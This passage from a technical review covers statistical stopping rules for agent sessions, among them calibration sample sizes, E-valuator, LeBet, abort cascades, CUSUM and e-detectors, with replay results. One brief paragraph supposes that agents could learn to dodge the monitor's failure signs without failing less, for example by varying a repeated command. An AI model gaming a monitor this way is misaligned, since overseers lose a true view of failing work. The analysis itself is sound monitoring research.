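With both parameters at 5%, this means 59 healthy sessions, or 29 if α is raised to 10%. In Gao's audit, one benchmark had only 23 independent healthy cases, so the monitor could never raise an alarm. Gao counts this as an abstention rather than a false-alarm rate of zero.

The same formula applies when an operator wants to certify a finished stopping rule. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, study a cascade that can stop an agent after any of its first six rounds. They choose its settings from 46,656 combinations, and such a wide search can favour one that did well on the search data by chance. For a formal guarantee, they freeze the chosen rule and check it on new successful sessions. Certifying with 95% confidence that the rule lets at least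 98% of successful sessions finish requires at least 149 new ones, and certifying 99% requires at least 299. These numbers are enough only if the rule stops none of the sessions in the sample.

| Permitted false-alarm rate | Control on average | 95% confidence, no false alarms in the sample | 95% confidence, one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 49 | 149 | 236 |
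| 1% | 99 | 299 | 473 |

If an agent succeeds half the time, collecting 299 successes takes about 598 attempts. At the $5 to $15 per complex run that Bhardwaj reports, this would cost roughly $3,000 to $9,000, although an operator with existing logs would pay less.

The high-probability guarantee also needs independent sessions, and Gao notes that exchangeability alone is not enough. Eight attempts at one task are not independent if the task's difficulty affects them all. Ruan and colleagues report results for a single check after the first round, where the target was to keep 95% of successful sessions. Thresholds from the ranking rule kept only 93.3% and 94.0% for two of three models, while thresholds from a binomial bound kept 96.6% to 97.7% for all three. Dependence between sessions may explain the two shortfalls. The data contained several attempts at each task, so the calibration sets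 probably held less information than the number of sessions suggested.

### Future sessions that differ from past ones

Both kinds of guarantee assume that future healthy sessions come from the same source as the calibration sessions. A new model version, a new tool or a change in what users ask for can break this assumption. Live tests show how much alarm rates change when that happens.

Longer sessions raise the false-alarm rate, and a change in length is easy to overlook. Suppose a threshold gives a 5% false-alarm rate in sessions with ten independent looks. If the agent starts taking on tasks with twenty looks, the rate rises to 9.8%, and with forty looks it reaches 18.5%. Session lengths can vary as long as they vary in the same way in the calibration sessions. An e-process with fair bets doesn't require session lengths to match those in past sessions.

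The choice of past sessions can also bias the threshold. If an earlier monitor stopped the most suspicious sessions, nobody knows how they would have ended, so the operator has to leave them out. The remaining healthy sessions have lower maxima than usual, so the new threshold will be too low.

Even with a perfect match, the false-alarm rate is an average over tasks. If 90% of healthy sessions are coding tasks with a 2% rate and 10% are research tasks with a 32% rate, the overall rate is 5%. To extend the guarantee to each kind of task, the operator has to calibrate each kind separately. Ten kinds would need 59 healthy sessions each, or 590 in all. Having 95% confidence that all ten thresholds are valid at once would take 104 sessions each, or 1,040 in all, if δ is split evenly among them.

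The operator also needs correct labels. Failing sessions mislabelled as healthy tend to have high maxima, so they raise the threshold and reduce power. With 99 sessions and control on average, five such mistakes could fill the top five places on the list. Labelling messy but healthy sessions as failures removes high maxima and increases false alarms.

These guarantees don't ensure that the monitor will detect any failures. If the highest scores in failing sessions have the same distribution as those in healthy ones, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate catches only 5% of failures. More calibration data would make that threshold more precise but wouldn't help it catch more failures. A better alarm score can help. When Sadhuka and colleagues replayed recorded sessions, PAC thresholds on estimated likelihood ratios caught more failures than PAC thresholds on the raw verifier scores.

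## Experiments that replay recorded agent runs

No theorem gives the number of failures that a calibrated threshold will catch, so researchers measure power on recorded sessions.

### How a replay works

The researcher feeds finished sessions with known outcomes to the monitor one step at a time. The replay of each session ends at the first alarm. Because the recording continues past that point, the researcher can check whether the alarm was right, which an operator who ends a live session cannot do.

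Replay also gives an estimate of the savings, usually in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The tokens the agent used after the alarm count as saved. An operator could save 16% of the tokens, on average, by refusing 16% of the tasks at random, but would also lose 16% of the successes on average. A useful monitor therefore has to lose a smaller share of the successes than it saves of the tokens.

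Most studies calibrate on some of the sessions, test on the others and repeat this with many random splits. Sadhuka and colleagues used 50 splits and Ruan and colleagues used 20. All the splits draw on the same recordings, so the spread in results reflects how the sessions were randomly divided and gives little information about how the results would vary on new tasks.

Many papers report precision, the share of alarms that are correct, but even a poor monitor has high precision when most sessions fail. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) replayed the actions of SWE-agent, a coding agent, to a monitor that tracks how often the agent cycles through the same states. The monitor caught 95.5% of failures with a precision of 85.9%, and the paper calls it reliable, but that precision was only 1.02 times the paper's baseline. If the baseline is the share of sessions that fail, as is usual, about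 84% of sessions failed, and the monitor raised alarms in more than 80% of the healthy ones. In that case, an alarm in every session would have scored slightly better on F1, the paper's combined measure of precision and power. The monitor was more useful with a much higher threshold, where it caught only 11.3% of failures but raised no false alarms.

### Learning the likelihood ratio from past sessions

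E-valuator, the method of Sadhuka and colleagues, estimates a likelihood ratio from past sessions and sets a PAC threshold on it. Estimating the probability of a whole sequence of scores directly would be hard. Bayes' rule offers a shortcut, because it is enough to estimate the chance that a session is healthy given its scores so far. If g_t is that estimate after step t and π is the share of all sessions that are healthy, the estimated ratio is

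M_t = [(1 − g_t)/g_t] × [π/(1 − π)].

The second factor removes the base rate, so the ratio reflects only the evidence from the session itself. If 57% of sessions are healthy and the scores after three steps suggest a 30% chance that this one is, the ratio is (0.7/0.3) × (0.57/0.43), or 3.1. For each step, E-valuator fits a separate logistic regression that uses every score up to that point.

The experiments covered six datasets and three agents. Two of the agents, Aviary and OctoTools, call tools, and Claude Haiku 3.5 estimated the chance of success after each call. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned step by step without tools while a process-reward model scored the steps. In the table, AUC is the chance that the verifier scores a random healthy session above a random failing one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

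| Dataset | Questions | Agent | Verifier's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | medical exams | OctoTools | 0.700 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.692 |
| HotpotQA | questions that combine several facts | Aviary | 0.654 |
| AIME | harder competition mathematics | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.624 |
| GSM8k | school mathematics | Aviary | 0.602 |
| MMLU-Pro | many academic subjects | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.592 |

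These are weak verifiers. Sadhuka and colleagues compared E-valuator with simpler ways of using the same scores. The raw verifier stops a session when its estimated chance of success falls below α. The thresholded verifier uses the same score with a PAC threshold. Randomised Ville uses the estimated ratio with the threshold 1/α, plus the random threshold at the last step. On HotpotQA, with a false-alarm limit of 40%, the results were:

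| Method | Power | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Raw verifier | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Randomised Ville | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Thresholded verifier | 0.36 | 0.12 |

At a 40% limit, which few operators would accept, the raw verifier catches slightly more failures than E-valuator but wrongly stops almost twice as many healthy sessions. Randomised Ville exceeds the limit by only one percentage point.

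The thresholded verifier stays far below the limit, which could explain part of its low power. A mixture that randomly picks either the thresholded verifier or the raw one before each session allows for this. With the odds set to match E-valuator's false-alarm rate of 0.31, the mixture has a power of 0.55, compared with 0.78 for E-valuator, so the history of scores contains information that the single worst score does not. The thresholded verifier probably stays so far below the limit because of ties. A language model asked for a probability tends to give round numbers, and if many sessions share the same worst score, no threshold can separate them.

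Recalibrating the verifier doesn't solve the problem. A score is calibrated, in the usual sense, if 70% of the sessions scored 0.7 turn out healthy, and likewise for every other value. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example in which calibrated scores don't guarantee the intended false-alarm rate. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 sessions have a score of 0.005, the other 100 have a score of 0.5, and both scores are accurate. About 50 sessions in each group are healthy. An operator who stops every session scored below 0.01, hoping for a 1% false-alarm rate, stops about half of the healthy ones.

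E-valuator stayed within its limit on all six datasets at every level tested. Among the methods that stayed within their limits, it had the highest power or tied for the highest. In the examples shown for MATH, most alarms came right after the first step. On that dataset, replacing logistic regression with another standard classifier changed the results little. The amount of calibration data also made little difference, although results varied more between splits with only 100 labelled sessions.

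E-valuator's token savings are less impressive. On MATH, running every session to the end gave 57% accuracy and used 381,804 tokens. E-valuator used 84% of those tokens and reached 49% accuracy. Refusing a random 16% of the problems would have given 48%, so E-valuator gained only about one percentage point over random refusal. The other methods did worse than random refusal, needing over 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy, presumably because they stopped some sessions that would have succeeded and stopped failing ones too late to save much. The gain was clearer on E-valuator's best dataset, where it kept 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

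### A single threshold does about as well

Schirmer and colleagues tested whether learning the ratio is worth the extra work. They compared two monitors that apply a single threshold to the raw verifier score with two versions of E-valuator. One raw-score threshold was set by conformal risk control and the other with the stricter high-probability bound. One version of E-valuator uses a PAC threshold, and the other uses Ville's inequality and raises an alarm when the estimated ratio reaches 1/α. All four monitors received the same scores and calibration sessions.

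The main test used MATH again, with Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, a small open model that solved 26%. A newer process-reward model scored each step. The high-probability threshold had about the same power as the PAC version of E-valuator. Conformal risk control, which gives a weaker guarantee, had somewhat more power than the high-probability threshold.

This seems to contradict the HotpotQA result, where a PAC threshold on the raw score caught fewer than half as many failures as E-valuator. The verifiers may explain the difference. The score history adds little if one very low score is already good evidence of failure, but it helps when the scores are noisy and only several together can reveal a failure. E-valuator also has to reserve half its calibration sessions for fitting the classifiers. The PAC version of E-valuator had the most power on conversations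 in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, while the single thresholds had the most on a second dataset with a verifier trained for the purpose. The single threshold is much easier to build.

The single thresholds also raised their alarms earlier, after about half of the session on MATH, while the E-valuator versions took much longer. Schirmer and colleagues measure delay as the fraction of the session that has passed when the alarm is raised, and average it over the failing sessions that each monitor caught. This average can penalise a monitor for catching more failures. Suppose one monitor catches 50 failures, all at the halfway point, and another catches the same 50 at the same point plus 30 more at the end. The second is at least as good in every session, yet its average delay is 0.69 instead of 0.5. This may explain some of the reported gap, because the E-valuator versions did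 catch more failures in that test. A fair comparison would use only the sessions that both monitors caught, or count a missed failure as a delay of 1.

The choice of verifier mattered more than the choice of test. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the process-reward model's score with the probability that Mistral had already assigned to the least likely token in each step. With the same monitors and a false-alarm limit of about 30%, power fell from over 0.9 to about 0.5.

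### Why the Ville version broke its limit

On Mistral, the version of E-valuator that relies on Ville's inequality exceeded false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%. It stayed within higher limits on Mistral and within every limit on Claude Haiku. Ville's inequality is a theorem, so the excess false alarms must come from the estimated ratio, which isn't a true e-process.

The formula for M_t suggests why the trouble appeared on the weaker model at the strictest levels. With α = 5%, the ratio has to reach 20. Only 26% of Mistral's sessions are healthy, so the ratio reaches 20 when the classifier puts the chance of a healthy session at 1.7% or less. Few healthy sessions in the calibration data score that low, and an estimate of 1.7% when the true chance is 4% more than doubles the ratio. For Claude Haiku, with 90% of sessions healthy, the ratio reaches 20 once the estimate falls to 31%, where an error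 of two percentage points has little effect on it.

Fitting a separate classifier at each step adds to the problem, because the estimated ratios need not form a martingale in healthy sessions as the true ratio does. The monitor stops at the first look where the estimated ratio crosses the threshold, so a single classifier that overestimates the ratio can cause a false alarm even if all the others are accurate. A PAC threshold corrects for this because it comes from the highest estimated ratios in healthy sessions, which already include the classifiers' errors.

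The randomised rule in the earlier comparison has another weakness, which better classifiers would not fix. It lowers the threshold at the last step, but the estimated ratio doesn't account for the session having just ended. Suppose the scores are useless, 90% of healthy sessions end after one step, and all other sessions end after two. The ratio is 1 after the first step and 10 after the second, because a failing session is ten times as likely to reach the second step. With α = 5%, the final threshold is a random number between 0 and 20. A healthy session then triggers an alarm 5% of the time if it ends after one step and 50% of the time if it ends after two, or 9.5% overall. This may have contributed to the violations that Sadhuka and colleagues found, which they attribute to estimation error.

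*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) shows how to repair a learned ratio at one look. Applied to sessions, the method compares the new session's estimated ratio L with those of n healthy past sessions:

E = (n + 1) × L_new / (L_new + L_1 + … + L_n).

Each session's L comes from an estimator that was not fitted on that session. If the new session is healthy, it is interchangeable with the others, so E averages at most 1 however poor the estimator is. If the estimator doubles every ratio, E stays the same because the factor cancels. E can't exceed n + 1, so reaching 20 requires at least 19 healthy sessions, the same number that split conformal calibration needs at α = 5%.

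The repair makes E a valid e-value at each look separately, but a series of valid e-values isn't automatically an e-process. Repeated checks are therefore still a problem for an operator who stops at the first look where E reaches 20. One simple solution is to assign each look a weight in advance, with the weights adding up to 1, and stop when the weighted sum of the e-values so far reaches 20. This keeps the 5% limit however the e-values depend on each other but, like the union bound, loses power as the number of looks grows.

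### Readable rules that feed a bet

Chen and colleagues built LeBet on rules that a person can read, whereas the verifiers described above produce a score whose basis nobody can inspect. Each rule combines simple conditions, such as "at least two tool errors in the first 20 steps". A language model helped propose conditions, which the researchers expanded into a pool of 5,356. They then used a random local search to look for a set of rules that fire often in failing sessions and less often in healthy ones.

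At each step, X_t is 1 if any rule fires and 0 otherwise. The evidence after t steps is

E_t = E_{t−1} × exp(λX_t) / (1 − p + p·exp(λ)), with E_0 = 1,

where p is a reference firing rate and λ sets the size of the bet. If the rules fire at rate p, the bet is fair. LeBet raises an alarm when E_t reaches 1/α, and only between steps 50 and 500.

The test used Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, in which an agent must fix real bugs in open-source Python code. The search learned seven rules from 180 sessions, and the other 120 were used for evaluation. In 31 of the 34 healthy training sessions, the running share of steps on which a rule fired never rose above 68% from step 50 onward. In about 40% of the failing ones, it never fell below 88%. LeBet sets p to 78%, halfway between the two, and λ to about 0.328. A step on which a rule fires multiplies the evidence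 by 1.065, and any other step multiplies it by 0.768.

Chen and colleagues set α = 1%, so the monitor stops a run only when the evidence reaches 100. The evidence is multiplied by 1.065 each time a rule fires on a step, so even if a rule fires on every step, the monitor can't stop a run before step 73. For it to stop a run at step 100, rules must have fired on at least 95 of the 100 steps.

| | Evaluation sessions |
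|---|---|
| Failing sessions stopped | 29 of 98 (29.59%) |
| Healthy sessions stopped | 3 of 22 (13.64%) |
| Input and output tokens saved | 34.46% |
| Success rate of all sessions | 18.33% |
| Success rate of sessions not stopped | 21.59% |

LeBet allows more error than its 1% limit, α, so a false-alarm rate of 13.64% (three false alarms in 22 sessions) is not clearly a breach. The search also allowed 10% of healthy training sessions to exceed the reference rate, which raises the limit to 11% for a rule fixed in advance. The limit is looser for a rule learned from the data, and very loose with only 34 healthy training sessions. Even under ideal conditions, the simplified form of the theorem permits a false-alarm rate of about 34% at 90% confidence. The observed result would be unsurprising at a true rate of 11% and very unlikely at 1%, but the sample is too small for a precise estimate,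 with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 35%.

LeBet beats the yardstick, losing 14% of the successes while saving 34% of the tokens. However, the results table compares it only with running every session to the end. LeBet stops nothing before step 73, so the obvious comparison is a plain turn cap near that step, which the table doesn't include. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) trains a small language model to read the session and reports token savings of 15–20% for three coding models at a stricter false-positive budget of 5%.

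Readable rules make mistakes easier to understand. In one failing session, the agent kept trying an edit whose target text did not exist, and LeBet stopped it at step 73. LeBet also stopped a healthy session at step 73, on the same evidence: some rule had fired at every step of both sessions. The agent in the healthy session had to give uploaded files consistent permissions. It changed the setting at step 19, and a test at step 28 showed the right permissions, although the script's clean-up then failed. One rule that kept firing requires two tool errors in the first 20 steps, along with few recent test failures, and an agent can't undo its early errors. Another fires when an agent has repeated itself very little, which seems an odd sign of trouble. A developer could question both rules before using them, which would be hard with a probe. The replay counts this session as a lost success, though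 the code at step 73 might well have passed.

### Six gates and a searched budget

The abort cascade of Ruan and colleagues is the closest counterpart to alpha spending for agents. It has a gate at each of the first six rounds, and each gate may use part of a total error budget. The paper states this budget as recall, the share of healthy sessions that pass every gate, so a 90% recall target limits false alarms to 10% of healthy sessions.

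At each gate, a separate probe computes a score from the agent's hidden state, the model's internal activity as it finishes writing its action. Each gate also has its own threshold, set to keep a chosen share of healthy sessions with 95% confidence. The share can be 85%, 90%, 95%, 98%, 99% or 100%, so there are 46,656 ways to divide the budget across six gates. The search tries them all on a separate set of tasks and picks the one that saves the most tokens while keeping recall at least two percentage points above the target, to allow for chance.

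Ruan and colleagues recorded 800 sessions for each of three small models in TextCraft, a game about crafting items from recipes, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They compared the searched division with an equal allowance for every gate and with a single gate at the best round. The table shows the share of tokens saved.

| Environment and model | Equal, 90% recall | One gate, 90% recall | Searched, 90% recall | Searched, 95% recall |
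|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.3% | 40.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 3.4% | 22.0% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 5.9% | 29.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0% | 19.2% | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0% | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 8.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |

Dividing the 10% limit on stopped healthy sessions equally among the six gates saves almost nothing, because each gate's 1.7% share is too small to certify with the available data. Certifying with 95% confidence that a gate stops no more than 1.7% of healthy sessions takes at least 179 healthy calibration sessions, and the whole calibration set had only 160 sessions, including failing ones. A gate without enough data stops nothing. Raising each gate's limit to 5% reduces the requirement to 59 healthy sessions, but the six gates together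 can then easily exceed the 10% limit.

An equal division also takes no account of when the evidence arrives. Early gates can save the most computing, but they put every healthy session at risk. Over a third of sessions finish within two rounds, so later gates put fewer healthy sessions at risk and have less computing left to save. The best compromise depends on the probe. The probe's AUC for Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft was already 0.86 in the first round. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, it rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third, so allowing errors in the first round would have brought very little benefit. O'Brien and Fleming reserved most of the allowed error for later looks on principle, whereas the cascade uses past sessions to decide how to divide it.

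The cascade's large advantage over a single gate is harder to explain. On WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B, the cascade saved 6.6 times as much, although a single gate could also have waited until the third round. A shortage of calibration data may explain part of the difference. With only 30 healthy sessions in the calibration set, even the loosest available gate stops only about 6% of healthy sessions on average, so one gate can't use the full 10% allowed, but several gates together can. The advantage might shrink with more calibration data or a looser option for the single gate.

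Average recall stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the target in all 24 combinations of environment, model and target. Individual splits were less reliable. On TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, recall fell below the target in up to 4 of 20 splits. Without the two-point margin, it fell below the target in up to 12 of 20. At the strictest target, 97%, every split that failed had recall of at least 99.1% during the search, so the failures were not visible at that stage. This is a practical reason to certify the chosen cascade on fresh sessions.

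At 95% recall on WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B, the probe, which reads the model's hidden state, saved 41.6% of tokens, while a scorer using only the agent's visible behaviour saved 9.9%. Adding the visible behaviour to the probe brought no further gain. The scorer was deliberately crude, with a few features such as token probabilities and a count of error messages, so monitors that read the text of the session might do better. *StopLoss* (2026) trains such a monitor on short stretches of actions and results. It doesn't need the agent's activations, so it can be used with commercial models that hide them.

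Ruan and colleagues also tested the cascade on a harder case, ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. With Qwen-2.5-7B and a 95% target, it saved 10.7% of tokens and kept 94.3% of healthy sessions. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 106 of 477 attempts, which left few healthy sessions for calibration, and the cascade saved 2.4% of tokens. Saving little when data are scarce is at least safer than stopping healthy sessions.

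Collecting the recorded sessions also takes resources. If collecting 800 of them were the only overhead, the cascade would have to monitor about 1,300 new sessions to offset it at a 60.2% saving, and about 3,200 at 24.7%. Ruan and colleagues did not measure the ongoing overhead of extracting hidden states, which would raise both numbers.

### Short sessions, weak agents and a single recorded future

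Most of these sessions are far shorter than the work people now give to agents, so the stopping thresholds had little chance to fail. The cascade's environments allow at most 10 or 20 rounds, and its gates cover only the first six. Sadhuka et al. and Schirmer et al. mostly studied answers to questions, mathematical solutions and conversations. LeBet is the exception, with sessions of up to 500 steps, but its evaluation included only 22 healthy sessions.

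Several of the agents also fail most of the time, which makes stopping look better than it would with a stronger agent. In the SWE-bench Lite evaluation, 29 of LeBet's 32 alarms were correct. If the same detection and false-alarm rates applied to 1,000 sessions of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the monitor would stop about 30 sessions that would have failed and 123 that would have succeeded, so four out of five alarms would be wrong. The rates would probably change too, since a stronger agent's failures may look less like obvious loops and repeated errors.

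Replaying recorded runs can't show how agents would adapt to a monitor, because their actions were fixed before the monitor existed. In use, developers would tune their prompts and train new models on sessions the monitor didn't stop, and an agent could come to avoid the signs of failure without failing less often. For example, a rule that counts exact repetitions of a failed command misses an agent that adds a space each time.

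A recording also shows only one way the session could have continued. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a session that recovered after an alarm might have failed on another attempt from the same point. Calling that alarm false assumes the session would always have recovered. *RESCUE* (2026) addresses this problem in tests of robot controllers by saving the complete state of the robot and its controller at regular points. The researchers restore the state at the alarm, try several interventions from there, and estimate each one's expected cost and chance of finishing the task within the remaining budget. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) similarly argues that researchers studying coding agents should test the prediction of failure together with the action that follows the alarm. The decision to restart a stopped session depends on these measurements,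 because an alarm can correctly predict failure but come too late for any available intervention to save the task.

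## Experiments on failures that begin partway through a session

Wald's test compares a session that is healthy throughout with one that is failing throughout, but an agent may work well for an hour, then misread one result and fail from then on.

### Why a good start delays the alarm

With the verifier that flags 10% of steps in a healthy session and 30% in a failing one, the log of the likelihood ratio falls by an average of 0.1163 per healthy step, so after 200 healthy steps it is about −23.3. The flags observed by then are about 13 billion times more probable if the session is healthy throughout than if it is failing throughout. If the session then starts failing, the log rises by an average of 0.1537 per step. It takes about 171 steps to rise by 26.3 and reach the alarm threshold of ln 20, or about 3.0, compared with 19.5 steps in a session that fails from the start.

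The arithmetic is correct, but the test is unsuitable because it leaves out the possibility that a session starts well and then begins to fail. Two hundred good steps are overwhelming evidence against failure throughout the session, but little evidence about whether it turned bad at step 201.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, annotated with help from AI tools. Most faults occurred early, often before the step that human labellers had called decisive, so a test that starts at step 1 loses little in such runs. It could lose more in a long single-agent session, where even a fault in the first tenth may follow a hundred healthy steps.

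### A sum that never falls below zero

E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge proposed a remedy in 1954, for quality control in manufacturing. His cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the same log-likelihood ratios but resets to zero whenever the total would become negative:

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + ln[f₁(x_n)/f₀(x_n)]), with W_0 = 0.

Good steps therefore can't create a deficit that flags must offset after a later failure. In the example, any three flags within four steps push the sum past ln 20, whether they come at step 5 or step 5,000. The approximation used above gives a delay of about 19 steps, however long the healthy phase lasted. Averaging over all possible flag histories gives 16.5 steps when the sum starts at zero. This is shorter because the floor also limits how far unflagged steps can lower the sum early in the failure.

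This speed comes with a weaker guarantee about false alarms. For a CUSUM, the usual measure is the average run length, which is the average number of looks before a false alarm in a session that never goes wrong. In 1971, Gary Lorden asked which rule has the shortest delay for a given average run length, judging each rule by its average delay under the worst possible failure time and prior history. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, reports that he proved the CUSUM comes close to the best possible delay as the average run length grows. George Moustakides showed in 1986 that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion, though *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) notes that the exact result applies to a slightly modified version.

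Both theorems assume independent observations and known distributions before and after the change. For long average run lengths, the best delay is roughly

ln(average run length) / D,

where D is the average log evidence per failing step, here 0.1537. Doubling the average run length therefore costs only about 4.5 more steps of delay.

### A false alarm in every endless session

A CUSUM with a fixed threshold will eventually raise a false alarm if a healthy session never ends. In the example, a healthy step has a 10% chance of a flag, so three flags in a row are rare but certain to happen eventually. With a threshold of ln 20, the average run length before a false alarm is about 238 steps.

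The time to a false alarm is roughly exponentially distributed, so about 57% of healthy sessions would have one within 200 steps and over 98% within 1,000. The likelihood ratio test with the same threshold of 20 would raise a false alarm in at most 5% of healthy sessions, however long they ran.

An operator who caps the session length can again limit the false-alarm rate over a whole session by raising the threshold. For a cap of 200 steps, the CUSUM needs a threshold of about ln 300 to keep that rate near 5%, and the detection delay grows to about 37 steps. Setting the threshold from the highest CUSUM values in healthy past sessions also works. If healthy sessions grew to 2,000 steps, a threshold of ln 300 would give false alarms in about 39% of them.

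Without a cap, the threshold has to rise during the session. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, use

ln(ζ(r) n^r / α) at look n,

where r is any number above 1 and ζ(r) is the sum of 1/k^r over all k. A CUSUM crosses its threshold only if the likelihood ratio counted from some starting look k does so. By Ville's inequality, the chance of this for a given k is at most α/(ζ(r)k^r), and these chances add up to α. This is alpha spending over the possible starting times of the failure. With r = 1.5 and α = 5%, the delay after 200 healthy steps is about 81 steps.

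Even a correctly set threshold can produce unwanted alarms if healthy sessions change too. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) applied a related detector to blood tests from heart attack patients. If a patient's potassium never changed, one threshold should have given an alarm within 60 measurements 28% of the time, and a stricter one 5% of the time. Among survivors, the actual rates were 39% and 23%. The paper concludes that survivors' potassium levels also change, though by less. An agent's behaviour may likewise change when it finishes reading files and starts editing, and an alarm triggered by this real change will still count as false.

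### E-detectors

The CUSUM uses likelihood ratios, so it requires the probability of each score before and after the change. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) replaces these ratios with e-processes, which require only that each bet be fair in a healthy session.

Imagine that a new bettor arrives before every look with $1 and starts betting that the session has just turned bad. If all the bets are fair, the bettors who have arrived by look n hold $n between them on average. An e-detector M is any non-negative process that satisfies the corresponding inequality in healthy sessions,

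E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ],

for every stopping time τ. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches A. Then M_τ is at least A at the alarm, so the expected time to a false alarm is also at least A.

The bettors' total wealth is one e-detector. If L_n is the multiplier at look n, the total is

M_n = L_n × (M_{n−1} + 1).

When L_n is a likelihood ratio, this is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a classical alternative to the CUSUM. The wealth of the richest bettor is also an e-detector, and with a likelihood ratio it gives the CUSUM. Shin and colleagues applied their method to the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the detector found an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

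An average run length of A also limits early false alarms here. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) explains that the chance of a false alarm within m looks is at most m/A. To guarantee a chance of at most 5% over 200 looks, the operator therefore needs A = 4,000, which means a delay of about 54 steps in the flag example. The CUSUM's delay was shorter, at 37 steps, because its threshold was set using the exact flag probabilities.

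To limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, the bettors have to share a single dollar. The operator divides it among all possible starting times in advance, and each bettor holds its share in cash until its starting time. The bettors' total is then an ordinary e-process with a threshold of 1/α. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) uses shares that shrink slowly, so late starters still have something to bet. The bettor that starts at step 201 gets about 1/8,200 of a dollar. To bring the total to $20, the threshold for α = 0.05, that bettor alone would have to multiply its money by about 165,000, which takes 78 failing steps.

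The table shows approximate delays in the flag example, ignoring overshoot.

| Rule, with a threshold of 20 | Failure from the start | After 200 healthy steps | After 2,000 healthy steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bet from the first step | 19.5 | 171 | 1,533 |
| CUSUM | 19.5 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| One dollar shared over starting times | 26 | 78 | 98 |

Unlike the CUSUM, the first and third rules limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, even in an endless session. Liu and colleagues prove that any rule with such a limit must have a delay that grows at least with the logarithm of the healthy phase's length. Sharing the dollar is therefore close to the best an operator can do without a cap.

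Saha and Ramdas go further and let the detector learn what is normal from the session itself. This would suit agents whose healthy behaviour varies from task to task. However, the detector would miss a session that fails in the same way from its first step, because the behaviour never changes and so looks normal.

### Tests after thousands of healthy observations

Liu and colleagues tested whether the theory holds when a detector has to learn its bets. They compared their method with an earlier method that uses a reference sample of normal scores. Both methods must subtract a small penalty from each bet to allow for errors in that sample, so betting during the healthy phase reduces their wealth.

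When simulated scores shifted by one standard deviation, the earlier method's median delay was 24 observations if the shift came at the start and 216 if it came after 4,000 normal observations. In the late case, the new method caught 90% of the shifts within 72 observations, while the earlier one took 245. The gap was similar when a stream of photographs suddenly became corrupted after 8,000 clean images, with a median delay of 51 images for the new method and 245 for the earlier one. Both methods kept their false-alarm rates below 5%.

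These healthy phases are as long as those in an agent session lasting hours, so the slow reaction matters in practice. However, the observations were independent, and the theory assumes a permanent shift to one new distribution. Xie argues that a change in how each score depends on the past is more relevant for language models. The theory also fits poorly when an agent fixes an error and then makes a different one.

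### A monitor trained only on healthy agents

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested a CUSUM on agents, using 2,823 sessions in all. The agents ran on three small open models (Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B) and on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In many sessions, Dubey introduced one of four failures at a known step: looping, a series of tool errors, drift from the goal or corrupted information.

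The monitor needs no examples of failure. After each step, it records numbers describing the agent's text, its uncertainty about the words it chose and the action it took. An echo-state network, a fixed random network with a simple trained output layer, predicts the next step's numbers. The monitor converts the prediction error into a surprise score z_t and accumulates it:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − κ).

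The allowance κ brings the sum back towards zero when surprise is at an ordinary level. The monitor keeps separate sums for text, uncertainty and actions, and compares the largest with a threshold. Dubey set the threshold from the highest values reached in healthy sessions, to limit false alarms to 5%. The table gives the range of detection rates across collections of sessions with live agents.

| Introduced failure | Share detected |
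|---|---|
| Looping | 48–100% |
| Series of tool errors | 17–100% |
| Sudden change of goal | 66–86% in four of five collections |
| Malformed data from a tool | 5–50% |
| Wrong document from a search | 0–20% |

The monitor is much better at detecting strange behaviour than corrupted content. Adding measurements of what the tools returned raised the detection rate for corrupted content from 28% to 59%.

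In Dubey's example sessions, the alarm comes one step after the failure begins for all four broad kinds of failure. These few examples can't establish an average delay, and the main comparison groups sessions by how many steps remained after the failure began. The monitor caught 645 of the 1,002 sessions with introduced failures (64%). A monitor without memory, which measures only how unusual the latest step is, caught 429 (43%).

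| Steps remaining after the failure began | Advantage of the monitor with memory |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 9 percentage points |
| 4 to 8 | 14 percentage points |
| 9 or more | 40 percentage points |

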